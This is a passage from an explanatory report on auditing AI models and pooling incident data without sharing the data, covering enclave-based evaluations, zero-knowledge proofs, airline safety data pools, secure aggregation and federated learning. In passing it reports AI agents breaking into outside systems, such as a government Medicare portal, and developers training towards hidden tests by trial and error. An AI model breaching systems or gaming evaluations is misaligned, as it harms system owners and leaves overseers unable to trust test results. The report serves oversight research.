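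3. As the software loads, each layer takes a hash of the next one before handing over control. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the software changes. The chain runs from the firmware through the operating system to the evaluation program.
4. The chip signs the list of fingerprints. This signed proof of what is running is called attestation. The institute and the developer each compare the list with the fingerprints they expect, and send their data only if all of them match.

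The signed list also includes an encryption key that the enclave made when it started, so only that enclave can decrypt what the two sides send.

A fingerprint is useful only if people know which software it belongs to. Ideally the source code is public, and anyone can rebuild the program and get the same fingerprint. Attestation also doesn't show that a program is harmless, so someone has to read the code. If the evaluation program contained a line that emailed the questions to the developer, the chip would still sign its fingerprint.

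### The four steps of the pilot

Anthropic and AISI each set up a server running PySyft, OpenMined's software for letting outsiders run approved code on data they can't see. The enclave itself was on Microsoft's cloud and combined an AMD processor with an NVIDIA H100, a graphics processor (GPU) for AI. The evaluation then went as follows:

1. **Mock data.** A researcher looked at invented versions of the model and the questions, which had the same format as the originals but made-up contents.
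2. **Submitted code.** The researcher wrote the evaluation using the mock versions and submitted it with rules for what could go in, what could come out and when the code could run.
3. **Approval by both sides.** Staff at Anthropic and AISI read the code and the rules, could check the attestation, and signed. A shared log let both sides review every recorded action.
4. **Execution.** The two servers sent the model and the questions to the enclave over an encrypted channel. The code ran, the result went only to the researcher, and the enclave shut down and kept nothing.

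Agreeing on the evaluation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the code and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the other 96 per cent of the time writing, reading and approving. Timing seems to have started once everyone was on the call, so the total probably excludes the time spent setting up the servers and getting permission to take part. Participants found the technical detail difficult and asked for something as simple as the padlock a web browser shows for a secure site.

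The pilot is good evidence that two organisations can jointly approve a computation without showing each other their data, but it is no evidence that this would work for frontier models. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards. A frontier model would need a cluster of enclaves, and Trask and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between GPUs could leak details of how the model works. The researcher could also see GPT-2's whole architecture, and a frontier developer would want to hide its own. Finally, the researcher ran one agreed program, whereas many safety tests need repeated rounds of new questions.

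### Gemini and questions no model had seen

Two years later, Google DeepMind took part in a test with real secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced it on 27 August. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model whose weights Google keeps private. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, tested it on prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards. MLCommons had kept these prompts in reserve, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own private prompts. The testers could not see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

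The code that runs a model can also be a trade secret, which makes it awkward to let the other party read it. OpenMined's approach lets each party black out parts of its code. Software then checks that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list, such as one that adds two tables of numbers. No function on the list can send data out of the enclave.

This worked only partly for Gemini. Google's code relies on proprietary functions, and replacing them all with public ones would have been too much work for a pilot, so some code went through neither inspection nor the automatic check. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report, on Google's cloud. Outsiders could read the source code of the enclave's operating system but couldn't rebuild it to get the same fingerprint, because each build includes private signing keys.

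*Double Blind Evals* offers "cryptographic guarantees" that the prompts stayed secret. That somewhat overstates the protection, since an evaluator who distrusted Google in particular still had to trust it at several points. The setup was still much better than typing the questions into Google's ordinary service. The technical report includes no scores, so readers can't tell what either test showed about Gemini.

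### Larger models and their costs

Gemini ran on a single GPU. Other projects have put larger models into enclaves, though always models with public weights.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues used Amazon's enclaves, which had no GPU, in *Attestable Audits* (2025). At the speed they measured, producing 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) would take about 15 hours, compared with about 8 minutes on a GPU. They also had to compress the model to fit it into memory. The compressed model scored 51 per cent on a general knowledge test, compared with 59 per cent for the uncompressed version.

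In their design, but not in OpenMined's pilots, the enclave publishes the score in a public register together with the model's fingerprint. A customer can later check that the model she is using is the one that received the score, so a developer couldn't submit a safer version for testing and sell a different one.

GPU enclaves have removed most of the delay. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) measured the delay in a chat prototype with a 32-billion-parameter model. The largest model evaluated in an enclave so far seems to be GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters. The Brussels think tank Pour Demain ran it on eight GPUs, and *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports the results. McCann-Sayles and Verma write for Tinfoil, which makes the enclave software Pour Demain used.

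| Test | Model | Real secrets? | Reported cost of the enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined's 2024 pilot | GPT-2 | No | 71 seconds of transfer and computation, no comparison |
| Schnabl and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters, compressed | No | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, against $2.61 on an ordinary processor and $0.12 on a GPU |
| Hazy Research | Qwen, 32 billion parameters | No | Less than 1% extra delay with long inputs |
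| Pour Demain | GLM-5.1, about 744 billion parameters | No | About 7% extra time, or 33% with tools that read the model's internals |
| Google's 2026 pilot | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, size unpublished | Yes | Not measured; the technical report cites an NVIDIA figure of under 5% |

The two figures for GLM-5.1 differ because the enclave mainly slows traffic between the GPU and the main processor, all of which the hardware encrypts. The GPU itself computes at nearly full speed. There is normally little traffic because the GPU replays a recorded sequence of operations for each token. An evaluator who wants to look at the model's internal calculations has to switch the recording off. The main processor then issues hundreds of separate instructions per token, and each one is delayed. McCann-Sayles and Verma expect that better tools could keep most of the recording on.

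Even an extra third is acceptable for a test that a developer runs a few times a year. Trask and colleagues say in their 2026 report that legal agreements and code review are the main bottleneck, much as they were in the 28-minute call. They have not yet tried a model that needs many enclaves at once.

### What users still have to trust

Enclaves have had security flaws since the first commercial versions, and researchers have found new ones since the 2024 pilot. In some attacks, the attacker infers secrets from side effects such as timing. In others, the attacker interferes with the memory or the processor. Some attacks require physical access to the machine, which is a problem when the machine belongs to the company that the evaluator wants to keep out, as in the Gemini test.

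Manufacturers can repair many flaws with an update, and attestation lets users reject a chip that lacks the update. But attestation can't protect users from a flaw that only an attacker knows about.

Users of an enclave therefore still have to trust:

- the chip's manufacturer, which writes firmware that outsiders can't inspect and could forge attestations if it misused its keys
- the cloud provider, at least not to work with the manufacturer against them
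- the service that verifies the attestation, unless they do this themselves
- whoever read the code, since one overlooked line could leak the data.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that each party can rely on the attestation it trusts most. This makes the score more credible but the secrets less safe, because a flaw in any one of the enclaves would expose them. An institute with dangerous test questions might reasonably prefer a single enclave.

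### Searching training data from outside

An evaluator may want to know what data a model was trained on as well as how it behaves. OpenMined worked with EleutherAI, an AI research group, on a way to search a private training dataset without reading it. The method sent queries to the dataset and used PySyft without an enclave.

EleutherAI hosted more than 200,000 documents. Most were ordinary web text, and some came from a non-public AISI collection with a lot of material on three biological agents that stood in for more dangerous ones: a soil bacterium, the influenza virus and the common respiratory virus RSV. The evaluator used mock data to help write a keyword search. EleutherAI reviewed the code, ran it, looked through the roughly 60 documents it flagged and released only a summary.

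| Search term | Flagged documents that were relevant | Relevant documents that the search found |
|---|---|---|
| subtilis (the bacterium) | 79% | 79% |
| influenza | 21% | 57% |
| RSV | 11% | 60% |

For RSV, about nine in ten flagged documents were false alarms, and the search missed four in ten of the relevant ones. EleutherAI chose a simple method because it wanted to test the procedure, and a search that takes account of context would probably do better. The error rates in the table could be calculated only because somebody already knew which documents were relevant. Nobody has a list of the relevant documents in a real developer's data, so evaluators would first have to measure their search's accuracy on a collection of their own.

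The evaluator also had no proof that EleutherAI had searched the data it promised to. A developer with something to hide could remove suspicious documents before the search. EleutherAI lists this as a problem for future work. It gives no figures for cost, and a frontier model's training data is far larger than 200,000 documents.

### Proofs that need no special chip

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical way to show that a statement about a secret is true without revealing the secret. To prove a test result, the developer first publishes a commitment, which is like a fingerprint of the model's weights and prevents the developer from substituting different weights later. It then runs the test and computes a proof that the model with those weights got the claimed score. The auditor can check the proof without repeating the computation, a false claim would almost certainly fail the check,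 and neither side has to trust a chip manufacturer.

Such a proof protects the model but usually not the questions. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a scheme for proofs about language models, hides only the model's weights and internal calculations. The test text, the model's architecture and the claimed result are public. The developer does the computing, so it has to see the test. The virus institute would gain little from this, though the method could stop a developer from inventing its score on a public benchmark.

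Proofs also take far more time and computing power than enclaves. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) reports that both grow dramatically with the size of the model. Tests in which a model writes code are harder still, because the proof also has to cover running that code. In 2024, researchers at the University of Waterloo needed just under 15 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed one piece of text correctly. At that speed, a single machine would need about a month to prove the 3,000 answers in the virus test, and GLM-5.1 is more than 50 times as large as the model in the Waterloo work.

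Proofs might eventually fill the gap in EleutherAI's project. *ZKPROV* (2025) describes a way to prove that a model was trained on a particular authorised dataset without revealing the dataset. If a developer first proved which dataset it had used, an evaluator could search that dataset remotely and know it was the right one.

### Approved code and open-ended probing

Good safety testers follow up strange answers, so they rarely know all their questions in advance. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach went back to OpenAI twice, partly because they had found gaps in their data. If every follow-up needed 27 minutes of joint approval, as in the 2024 pilot, 100 of them would take 45 hours of both organisations' time. The developer would also see from each new program what the tester had become suspicious of.

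One reply is that the two sides need to approve a program only once if it is general enough. For example, a program that passes the tester's prompts to the model and returns the answers does not need to change when the prompts do. The Gemini test came close to this, since AVERI's staff decrypted and read the responses. In principle, AVERI could have kept sending new prompts without Google's approval.

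The developer can then no longer see what the tester is doing. A dishonest tester could use a model with its safeguards off to learn how to make a weapon, or collect enough of its answers to train an imitation. Limiting the number of questions would help prevent imitation, but a few answers might be enough to make the weapon. So this arrangement works best with testers the developer already trusts not to misuse the model, such as a government institute.

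Tests that look inside the model need a different solution, because a tester who could export any internal number could eventually export the weights. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface with a fixed set of permitted measurements, which testers could combine as they liked, plus controls on how much data leaves the enclave. According to the paper, the enclave hardware is ready for use, but the interface still needs building and testing.

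Developers could also let a second AI model do the probing inside the enclave. It would read each answer and write the next question, and only its summary would leave the enclave. This would need a single approval and show the tester nothing dangerous. But the tester would have to rely on the summary without seeing the transcripts. The Hugging Face investigators, who could check the transcripts themselves, found that their AI assistants were often unreliable.

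*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues for the alternative, which is to have evaluators work inside the company with access to its live internal systems. Most outside evaluators have not had such access. Embedded evaluators can follow a lead as it develops and examine things that no test of a model would reveal, such as OpenAI's decision to let its cybersecurity tests continue after an alert. But their secret questions are less safe on the developer's premises. Enclaves therefore seem better for fixed tests that an institute wants to repeat on every new version, while embedded evaluators seem better for exploratory work.

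Both depend on the developer's consent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that outsiders get access to frontier systems at the developer's discretion, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what is in place. Requiring both sides to approve also gives the developer a veto, which it could use to block a test it expects to fail. A shared log like the pilot's could record such refusals, and a regulator with access to it could ask for the reasons.

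## Pooling incident records that stay with their owners

A test in an enclave normally involves one developer and one tester. Finding out how often agents break into outside systems requires combining records from many companies, which may each want to keep their own. American airlines began pooling safety records in 2006, and at first each airline kept its records on its own premises.

### Sending the question to the airlines

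A modern airliner records more than 400 measurements during a flight, some of them 64 times a second, according to Melby's *ASIAS Data Analysis Insights* (2009). Airlines use these measurements to spot dangerous habits, such as approaching a runway too fast. They also collect written reports in which pilots describe their own mistakes.

One airline's records contain few examples of rare events. In August 2006, a Comair jet crashed after taking off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, then searched 5.4 million records, mostly in government collections, and found 116 earlier events of the same kind. An FAA official told AeroSafety World, in *Preventive Fusion (Expanded Version)* (2008), that probably no single airline's database would have revealed more than one.

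The FAA and the industry launched the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) in October 2007. It grew out of a NASA-built network that had a separate server on each airline's premises. The FAA (2020) told Congress that airlines in the early years would not provide their flight data on any other terms.

An audit of the NASA network, Chidester's *Voluntary Aviation Safety Information-Sharing Process* (2007), describes how an analysis worked:

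1. Each airline copied its flight measurements to the server on its premises, without the flight number or exact date. It kept the month, the airports and runways, and the aircraft model.
2. A committee of airlines, unions and the FAA approved a question, such as how often aircraft came in too steeply at a certain airport.
3. A central server at NASA sent the same search to every airline's server. Each server ran it on its own files and logged it, so the airline could see what outsiders had asked.
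4. The servers returned statistics and a list of matching flights. The central server combined them without showing the analyst which airline a flight belonged to, and each airline could compare its own result with the total.

Analysts at the centre could also open a graph of a single flight, although the file stayed on the airline's server. So the airlines kept control of their records without keeping them entirely secret.

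The network had extra rules for pilots' written reports. It returned no results for a query if fewer than three airlines had relevant data, and it hid any airport or aircraft type that only one airline used.

The second of these rules would be awkward for a pool of AI developers. Many airlines fly the Boeing 737, but only Anthropic makes Claude, so the pool would have to hide the name of nearly every model. A pool of companies that use AI agents would be much closer to the aviation case, because thousands of them may run the same model, and its developer would be in Boeing's position.

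### False alarms near mountains

The first ASIAS study looked at cockpit alarms that warn pilots when they are about to hit high ground. At several airports near mountains, these alarms were going off without an obvious reason. The FAA worried that pilots would get used to them and react too slowly to a real one.

The airlines' flight data showed where the alarms clustered. Analysts then laid the FAA's radar tracks over a map of the lowest altitudes that air traffic controllers may assign. AeroSafety World reports that controllers had given some flights very sharp turns or steep descents on the way to the runway. The version of the alarm software also seemed to matter. An airline with only its own data could not have seen that other airlines' crews were getting alarms in the same places.

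Analysts used the findings to look for other airports with the same problem. In 2009, a joint safety team of government and industry adopted three measures based on the study, according to the programme's own history, published by ASIAS. This is good evidence that pooled records can lead to changes in how people fly. Showing that the changes prevented a crash is harder, because airliners rarely fly into mountains.

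### Who controls the data, and why it moved

An executive board with members from the FAA, NASA, airlines, manufacturers and unions must approve every ASIAS analysis. MITRE, a non-profit that runs a research centre for the FAA, took over the technical work from NASA and signs an agreement with each airline. In 2009 its analysts still worked remotely on the airlines' servers and kept no copies of the data.

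The main rule is that the data may be used only to improve safety, never to punish anyone. Following this rule limits the FAA's own work, because its inspectors may not use the confidential data when they check on airlines. In a survey for the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA’s Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013), 74 per cent of the inspectors and analysts who knew about ASIAS said that national trends from it would improve their oversight. The FAA had planned to give its staff such trends in 2010, but by the time of the audit it had postponed this to December 2015.

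Airlines seem to have believed the promise. Seven signed up in 2007, by the programme's own count, and by 2013 there were 44, which together operated nearly all large-airline flights in the United States.

As trust grew, the airlines also agreed to move from their own servers to central storage. One reason the FAA gave was that the old design slowed the system and made analysis tools harder to apply. Analysts also wanted to merge all the data on a flight, including its measurements, the pilot's report, the radar track and the weather. In 2020 they were still doing this largely by hand, and the FAA was planning a central system to do it automatically, with the first functions due in 2021. ASIAS says that a study it completed that year, on faults in the radio signals that guide aircraft to the runway, was possible only with merged data.

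ASIAS could start only because the airlines kept their own data. But this arrangement limited what analysts could find out, and the airlines gave it up after seeing for some years that nobody misused their records. AI developers might follow the same path, though a leaked reasoning trace could help a rival developer far more than a leaked flight record could help a rival airline.

### Adding up numbers that nobody reveals

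The airlines had to trust NASA, and later MITRE, not to look at more than the board had approved. For simple totals, secure aggregation makes much of that trust unnecessary.

Suppose three firms, A, B and C, want to know their total number of incidents, but none wants to reveal its own count. Each pair of firms secretly agrees on a random number, called a mask. One firm in the pair adds the mask to its count and the other subtracts it. A and B agree on 7, A and C on 4, and B and C on 9.

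| Firm | Its incidents | What it does with the masks | What it sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | + 7 + 4 | 13 |
| B | 5 | − 7 + 9 | 7 |
| C | 3 | − 4 − 9 | −10 |
| Total | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The operator sees only 13, 7 and −10. Each mask is added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel and the operator gets the correct total of 10. Real systems draw the masks from a very large range, because small ones like these would partly reveal the counts.

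The method has weaknesses that matter in a small industry:

- **Missing firms.** If C's connection fails, the operator adds 13 and 7 and gets 20, although A and B had only seven incidents. Practical versions let the remaining firms cancel the leftover masks, at the price of extra messages.
- **Firms that work together.** B and C can subtract their own counts from the total and learn that A had two incidents. More members make this harder.
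- **False numbers.** If A enters 0 instead of 2, the total is 8 and nobody notices. The masks that protect an honest firm also protect a dishonest or careless one.

### Six firms and their cyber losses

Researchers at MIT tried a related method on real losses from cyberattacks. Companies had long been able to send such figures to a trusted third party, which would publish only averages. Companies often refused because the third party could get hacked or accidentally leak the data, according to Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most*.

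The MIT platform is called SCRAM (Secure Cyber Risk Aggregation and Measurement). Each firm encrypts its answers before sending them. The platform calculates with the encrypted numbers, without being able to read them, and produces an encrypted result. Every firm has to use its own secret key to help unlock that result, as MIT News explains in *Helping companies prioritize cybersecurity investments*, and the keys unlock nothing else. A firm that objects to a calculation can therefore prevent anyone from seeing the result by withholding its key.

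Six large firms took part in the first run in 2020. Vumetric's *MIT scientists unveil cybersecurity aggregation platform to gauge effective measures* (2020) reports that they entered which of 171 standard security measures they had adopted and what they had lost in 49 security incidents. The firms also linked their losses to the measures that had failed. (Vumetric's article mentions seven companies in one place, but Dark Reading's *Multiparty Encryption Allows Companies to Solve Security-Data Conundrum* confirms six.)

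All the firms said they blocked unauthorised ports, the numbered channels through which a computer exchanges data with a network. Yet Vumetric's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most* (2020) reports that attackers who got in through such ports had caused high losses, so the blocks either had gaps or were not kept up. A firm that had suffered one such attack might have blamed its own carelessness, but the firms' combined figures suggested a wider problem.

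With only six firms and 49 incidents, this is weak evidence. The platform also couldn't check what the firms entered. Encryption protects the numbers that go in, but it doesn't limit what people can infer from the result. If the total for one kind of failure is $50 million and five of the firms lost nothing that way, each of the five can tell that at least one rival had large losses.

Many of the firms that MIT approached wanted to see the results of the first run before contributing any data. The researchers hoped eventually to recruit 70 or 80 companies. MIT CSAIL's *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments* says that this many would let them estimate, in dollars, the risk of a particular defence failing. They later gathered data from 25 large firms in one industry and let each firm privately compare its defences with the group's. That comparison is useful, but 25 firms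 is well short of 70, even though the platform had removed the danger firms used to cite when refusing.

### Why noise is a problem for rare events

A series of totals can reveal a single firm's count even if nobody cheats. If firms A, B and C report a total of ten incidents, and a week later B and C report a total of eight, anyone can work out that A had two.

Differential privacy adds random noise to each published number so that an outsider who sees it can't be sure whether a particular incident happened. A setting called epsilon limits how much one incident can affect what outsiders see. At an epsilon of 1, adding or removing one incident changes the probability of any published answer by a factor of at most *e*, or about 2.7.

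The noise usually comes from the Laplace distribution, which makes small errors likely and large ones rare. Its spread depends on the sensitivity, which is the most that one incident can change the answer. For a simple count the sensitivity is 1, and the standard deviation of the noise is:

√2 × sensitivity / epsilon = √2 × 1 / 1 ≈ 1.4

If five developers have two incidents each, the true total is 10. If an operator adds the noise once to the total, the standard deviation is 1.4. If the developers don't trust the operator, each can add noise to its own count before sending it. The five errors partly cancel, but the standard deviation of the total still rises to √5 × 1.4, or about 3.2.

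| Who adds the noise | Standard deviation | Published total, 95 per cent of the time | Who sees exact numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator, once | 1.4 | About 7 to 13 | The operator |
| Each developer | 3.2 | About 4 to 16 | Nobody |

Noise does the most damage to small counts, such as those of serious AI incidents, which a regulator would worry about most. An error of three would hardly matter in a count of 10,000 reports from pilots, but in a count of ten serious AI incidents it could hide a 30 per cent rise or falsely suggest one.

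The example also protects only one incident at a time, but a developer may want to hide whether it had any incidents at all. If a developer could have up to ten, the sensitivity becomes 10, and even if noise is added only once, its standard deviation is 14, larger than the true total. Each further question uses up some of the protection, so a pool would have to limit the number of questions.

Developers can avoid some of the loss by combining the two techniques. Each developer adds only a small share of the noise and then masks its number, so the operator sees a total with about as much noise as a single party would have added. This brings the standard deviation back to about 1.4 without showing anyone the exact total, but ten incidents are still a small sample. Noisy totals seem better suited to near misses, which may number in the hundreds. For a handful of serious incidents, it is probably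 better to give the full records to a few people who have promised to keep them confidential.

### Three medicines regulators and a shared model

Counts don't help much with free text, and most incident reports contain a lot of it. Swissmedic, the Swiss medicines regulator, received about 5,500 reports of serious medical device incidents in 2023. It uses an AI tool called TRICIA to help staff decide which to handle first. The tool estimates how badly somebody was hurt, how often the device has failed, and whether anyone could have noticed the fault in time. Its severity estimates are right for about 81 per cent of Swiss reports.

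Other regulators were interested, but a model trained on Swiss reports doesn't suit them, and privacy and secrecy laws often stop them from pooling their own reports. Swissmedic therefore tried federated learning with the US Food and Drug Administration and the Danish Medicines Agency, as Horst, Loustalot and colleagues describe in *Federated learning* (2025).

A central server sends every participant the same model. Each participant trains it on its own reports and sends back the updated weights. The server then averages these, counting each participant in proportion to its number of reports. If one weight comes back as 0.3 from a regulator with 500 reports and as 0.6 from one with 1,000, the new value is (500 × 0.3 + 1,000 × 0.6) / 1,500 = 0.5. The server sends out the new model for the next round.

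The trial took place at a conference in Arkansas in 2024 and used only invented reports. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 500 for each of five participating computers, and each set dealt with a different kind of device, such as implants or wearable monitors. After three rounds, the shared model classified severity correctly in 49.01 per cent of cases, compared with 41.31 per cent for the best model trained on a single set.

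Horst and colleagues take this as a sign that joint training beats training alone, but the evidence is rather thin. Each computer had only about 100 reports for testing, so a gap of eight points could easily be chance. They also give no result for a model trained on all the reports in one place, so readers can't tell how much accuracy the regulators lose by keeping the data apart. And because the five sets differed by device and not by country, the trial couldn't show how differences between Danish and American reporting habits affect the model.

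The trial showed that three regulators can get the software to run together. They describe the accuracy as modest and attribute this to the small artificial dataset and the short training.

If the reports were real, the weights would need more protection when regulators exchange them, because an attacker can sometimes reconstruct training data from the weights. Secure aggregation can hide each regulator's weights from the server, but it would also make a participant whose bad data is spoiling the model harder to notice. A regulator could also skip the training and still receive the finished model.

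### An agreed format, an operator and a promise

ASIAS has run for almost two decades and SCRAM has produced results from real losses, whereas the regulators' project has not yet handled a real report. The aviation and cyber pools use very different technology, but both depended on the same groundwork.

Their members first had to agree on what to record. Flight data had no standard file format before NASA built its network, so the software suppliers had to create one. NASA's team also translated six formats for pilots' reports into a common list of events and causes. SCRAM avoided much of this work by asking every firm about the same published list of security measures.

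The 2013 auditors found that airlines sorted similar reports into different categories even with a common format. Horst and colleagues expect a similar problem among medicines regulators, because one may want to predict how badly a device hurts people and another how likely it is to fail again. Secure aggregation can't fix these differences, so a total from AI developers who define incidents differently would still be meaningless.

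Both pools also needed an operator that was neither a competitor nor a regulator of the members. Cryptography can stop the operator from reading the records, but somebody still has to write the questions, maintain the software and chase up members whose data is missing. This costs money, and the US government paid for the servers, software and network during the aviation project's first two years.

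Members also had a say in how others would use their data. ASIAS provides this through rules and through board seats for airlines and unions. SCRAM builds it into the technology, since no result appears without every firm's key. This veto is stronger than a promise, but it would be inconvenient in a pool of 44 members.

Another reason to join ASIAS is that, since 2010, it has let airlines compare their own safety figures with an anonymous industry average, which none of them could calculate alone. Members also see new findings first, though *No Turning Back* (Rosenkrans, 2011) reports that other airlines could get most of the information at industry meetings. The programme grew quickly even though airlines could free-ride in this way.

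Insurers might be able to do some of the groundwork for AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that they build a shared database from public incidents and their customers' private records, and that reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) press for a standard way of classifying incidents. It also suggests that insurers require a structured technical report before they settle a major claim. The travel company with the leaked passports would then have to fill in the same fields as every other insured company before its insurer paid the claim.

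Insurers would find it harder to promise not to use incident records against the companies that share them. MITRE has no reason to penalize an airline for a bad landing, but an insurer that learns of an incident will want to raise the premium. A shared insurance database would therefore need rules about who may see which company's records, and companies would probably still report only the incidents they wanted to claim for.

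## Which barriers fall when the data stays local

The case for leaving data with its owner is a short argument:

1. Developers withhold incident and evaluation data because sharing means handing it over.
2. Local computation lets others learn from the data without anyone handing it over.
3. So developers will share once the tools for local computation exist.

The argument fits some cases well. American airlines at first refused to provide flight data unless it stayed local, and Google let outsiders test Gemini in an enclave without giving them the model's weights.

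### Is handing over the real obstacle?

In several of the 2026 incidents, nobody needed a copy of the data. The Australian government needed an email saying that an agent had breached its Medicare portal, and one sentence from Google would have disclosed Gemini's three hacks. Both companies could have sent these messages promptly without sharing any logs.

Self-driving car companies are a better test of the argument because many already have the tools. The employees Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed in 2023 did not see privacy as a key barrier. Most already blurred the faces of people in the street, and companies were aggregating data and computing on it locally. Researchers had also proposed federated learning for cars' sensor data. The companies still shared little beyond what the law required, and Sandhaus and colleagues suggest that privacy may be an excuse for not sharing more.

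The employees feared revealing knowledge, and they named at least four kinds: how the company defines safety, how it builds its machine learning systems, where its cars fail, and where legal responsibility could shift. Running a query on the company's own computers would keep the raw records there and hide most of the engineering. But a useful answer would still have to reveal something about where the cars fail, because that is what everyone else wants to know.

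Even if the shared results revealed nothing sensitive, firms would need a reason to take part. A selfish firm does better by withholding data if sharing has any drawback and brings it no extra benefit. MIT's encrypted platform for data on cyber losses still attracted far fewer firms than its researchers had hoped. Keeping data local therefore seems likely to lead only some developers to share some data they would otherwise have withheld, and how much they share depends on which barrier was stopping them.

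### Eleven barriers and three mechanisms

The table compares each mechanism with sending a readable copy of the data. "Leaves" means the barrier is about as high as it would be with a copy. The ratings are judgements based on the trials and cases, since nobody has measured most of these effects.

| Barrier | Federated evaluation | Enclave | Pooled computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Removes for the test's owner, worsens for the model's owner | Reduces | Reduces |
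| Personal data | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces |
| Hazardous content | Reduces for the questions, worsens for the model | Reduces | Reduces, but also holds back the warning |
| Leaked test questions | Nearly removes | Reduces | Does not arise |
| Liability and discovery | Leaves | Mostly leaves | Leaves or worsens |
| Reputation | Leaves | Leaves | Reduces in a large group |
| Competition law | Leaves | Leaves | Reduces in a large group |
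| Unclear thresholds | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves |
| Undetected incidents | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves for counts, reduces for searches |
| Missing common formats | Worsens | Worsens | Worsens |
| Staff time | Worsens | Worsens | Worsens |

Local computation helps most with barriers that come from what the data contains. It does little about barriers that come from the consequences of an incident becoming known, and it makes the practical work harder.

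### Trade secrets, dangerous text and test questions

Enclaves do best on trade secrets because they protect both sides, whereas federated evaluation exposes the model.

Developers may pay for enclaves anyway, for security reasons. *AI Security Priorities* ranks confidential computing, which means running sensitive code and data inside enclaves, fourth in importance among measures to secure AI. The aim is to protect weights, code and data while a model runs. A developer that had already moved its models into enclaves for that reason would find it cheaper to let an outside institute test them there.

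Hazardous content is hard to share safely because the details that make it dangerous are often the ones that make it useful. If six developers share only their combined total of 40 successful jailbreaks, attackers can't learn from it how to carry one out, but the developers can't learn what to block either. Each developer could use an enclave to test its model against a rival's jailbreak without seeing the text, but would probably still need the text to fix any weakness the test revealed.

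Test questions are easier to protect. An enclave could have hidden the questions that OpenAI and Anthropic sent to each other's servers in 2025. Scores would still leak some information. A developer that sees its score after every change to a model can keep the changes that raise the score, and so train towards the test by trial and error. This is much slower than training on the questions, and testers can slow it further by limiting attempts.

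### Privacy law still applies

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any use of personal data, including use on the data owner's own computers, so it applies to federated learning. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, and Spain's data protection authority conclude in *TechDispatch #1/2025* (2025) that a decentralised design does not exempt anyone from data protection law.

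The two authorities point to three places where personal data may turn up: each participant's records, the model updates that participants exchange, and the finished model. Reconstructing records from the updates is difficult and recovers only a fraction of the records, but participants still need to assess each case and should not assume that the updates are anonymous. The paper is a technical briefing, not an official EDPS policy position, but at least one law firm reads the law the same way. Hogan Lovells' *AI and federated learning*, a note on drug development, also says that local training must meet GDPR standards and that the status of the updates depends on the case.

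Keeping data local has privacy advantages. Less data moves, a breach at one site is unlikely to expose everyone's records, and only the combined updates cross borders, which makes it easier to comply with rules on international transfers.

Newer guidance explains when a result counts as anonymous, and so falls outside the GDPR. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) in July. The public could comment until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). Several points in the draft matter for a pool of incident records:

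- **Totals can be personal data.** Techniques exist that reveal facts about single people from figures about a group. A count of passport leaks by country and day might describe one traveller.
- **Anonymity depends on who holds the data.** The same figure can be anonymous for a researcher and personal data for the company that still has the log.
- **Making data anonymous needs a legal basis.** The draft presumes that the original basis still holds if the work belongs to the same activity and serves the same purpose. A travel company that collected passport numbers to book flights may therefore need a separate justification for using its logs in an industry study.
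- **A contract is not enough.** A promise not to identify anyone can support technical protection but doesn't count as a legal prohibition.
- **Contractors share the owner's position.** If a firm handles data on another's behalf, the draft judges the data from the other's point of view. On that reasoning, an operator that runs a pool on its members' instructions could have duties under the GDPR even if it can't read what they send.

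The EDPB also suggests a practical test, which is to remove one person's record, produce the result again, and see whether an observer could still draw the same conclusion about that person. If so, the conclusion did not come from the person's own data. Differential privacy fits this test well because it limits how much any one record can affect the result.

### Subtracting one's own figure

Secure aggregation hides each firm's input, but a firm may still be able to work out another's input from the result. Suppose two developers learn that they had nine incidents between them. The one that had four then knows that the other had five. No encryption can prevent this, because the developer needs only the total and its own figure.

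Even with three firms, a shared total can still reveal roughly how many incidents one of them had. Suppose A had 35 incidents, B had three and C had two, for a total of 40. B subtracts its own three and knows that A and C had 37 together. If B guesses that A had all 37, its guess is less than 6 per cent too high. If a firm subtracts its own figure and gets zero, it knows that every other member reported zero.

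Public disclosures make it easier to work out one developer's count from a combined total. Suppose six developers publish a total of 12 break-ins, and four of them have already disclosed all of theirs, nine altogether. Anyone can work out that the other two had three between them, and each of those two can subtract its own count to get the other's. Because incidents in this industry tend to become public one by one, a total that doesn't reveal any company's count when it is published may do so months later.

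The aviation network's minimum of three airlines deals only with the simplest version of the problem. A pool could also publish yearly instead of weekly, or refuse to publish when one member accounts for most of the total. Both rules protect members by giving everyone else less information. The best remedy is a larger group, which favours pools of companies that use AI agents over pools of frontier developers.

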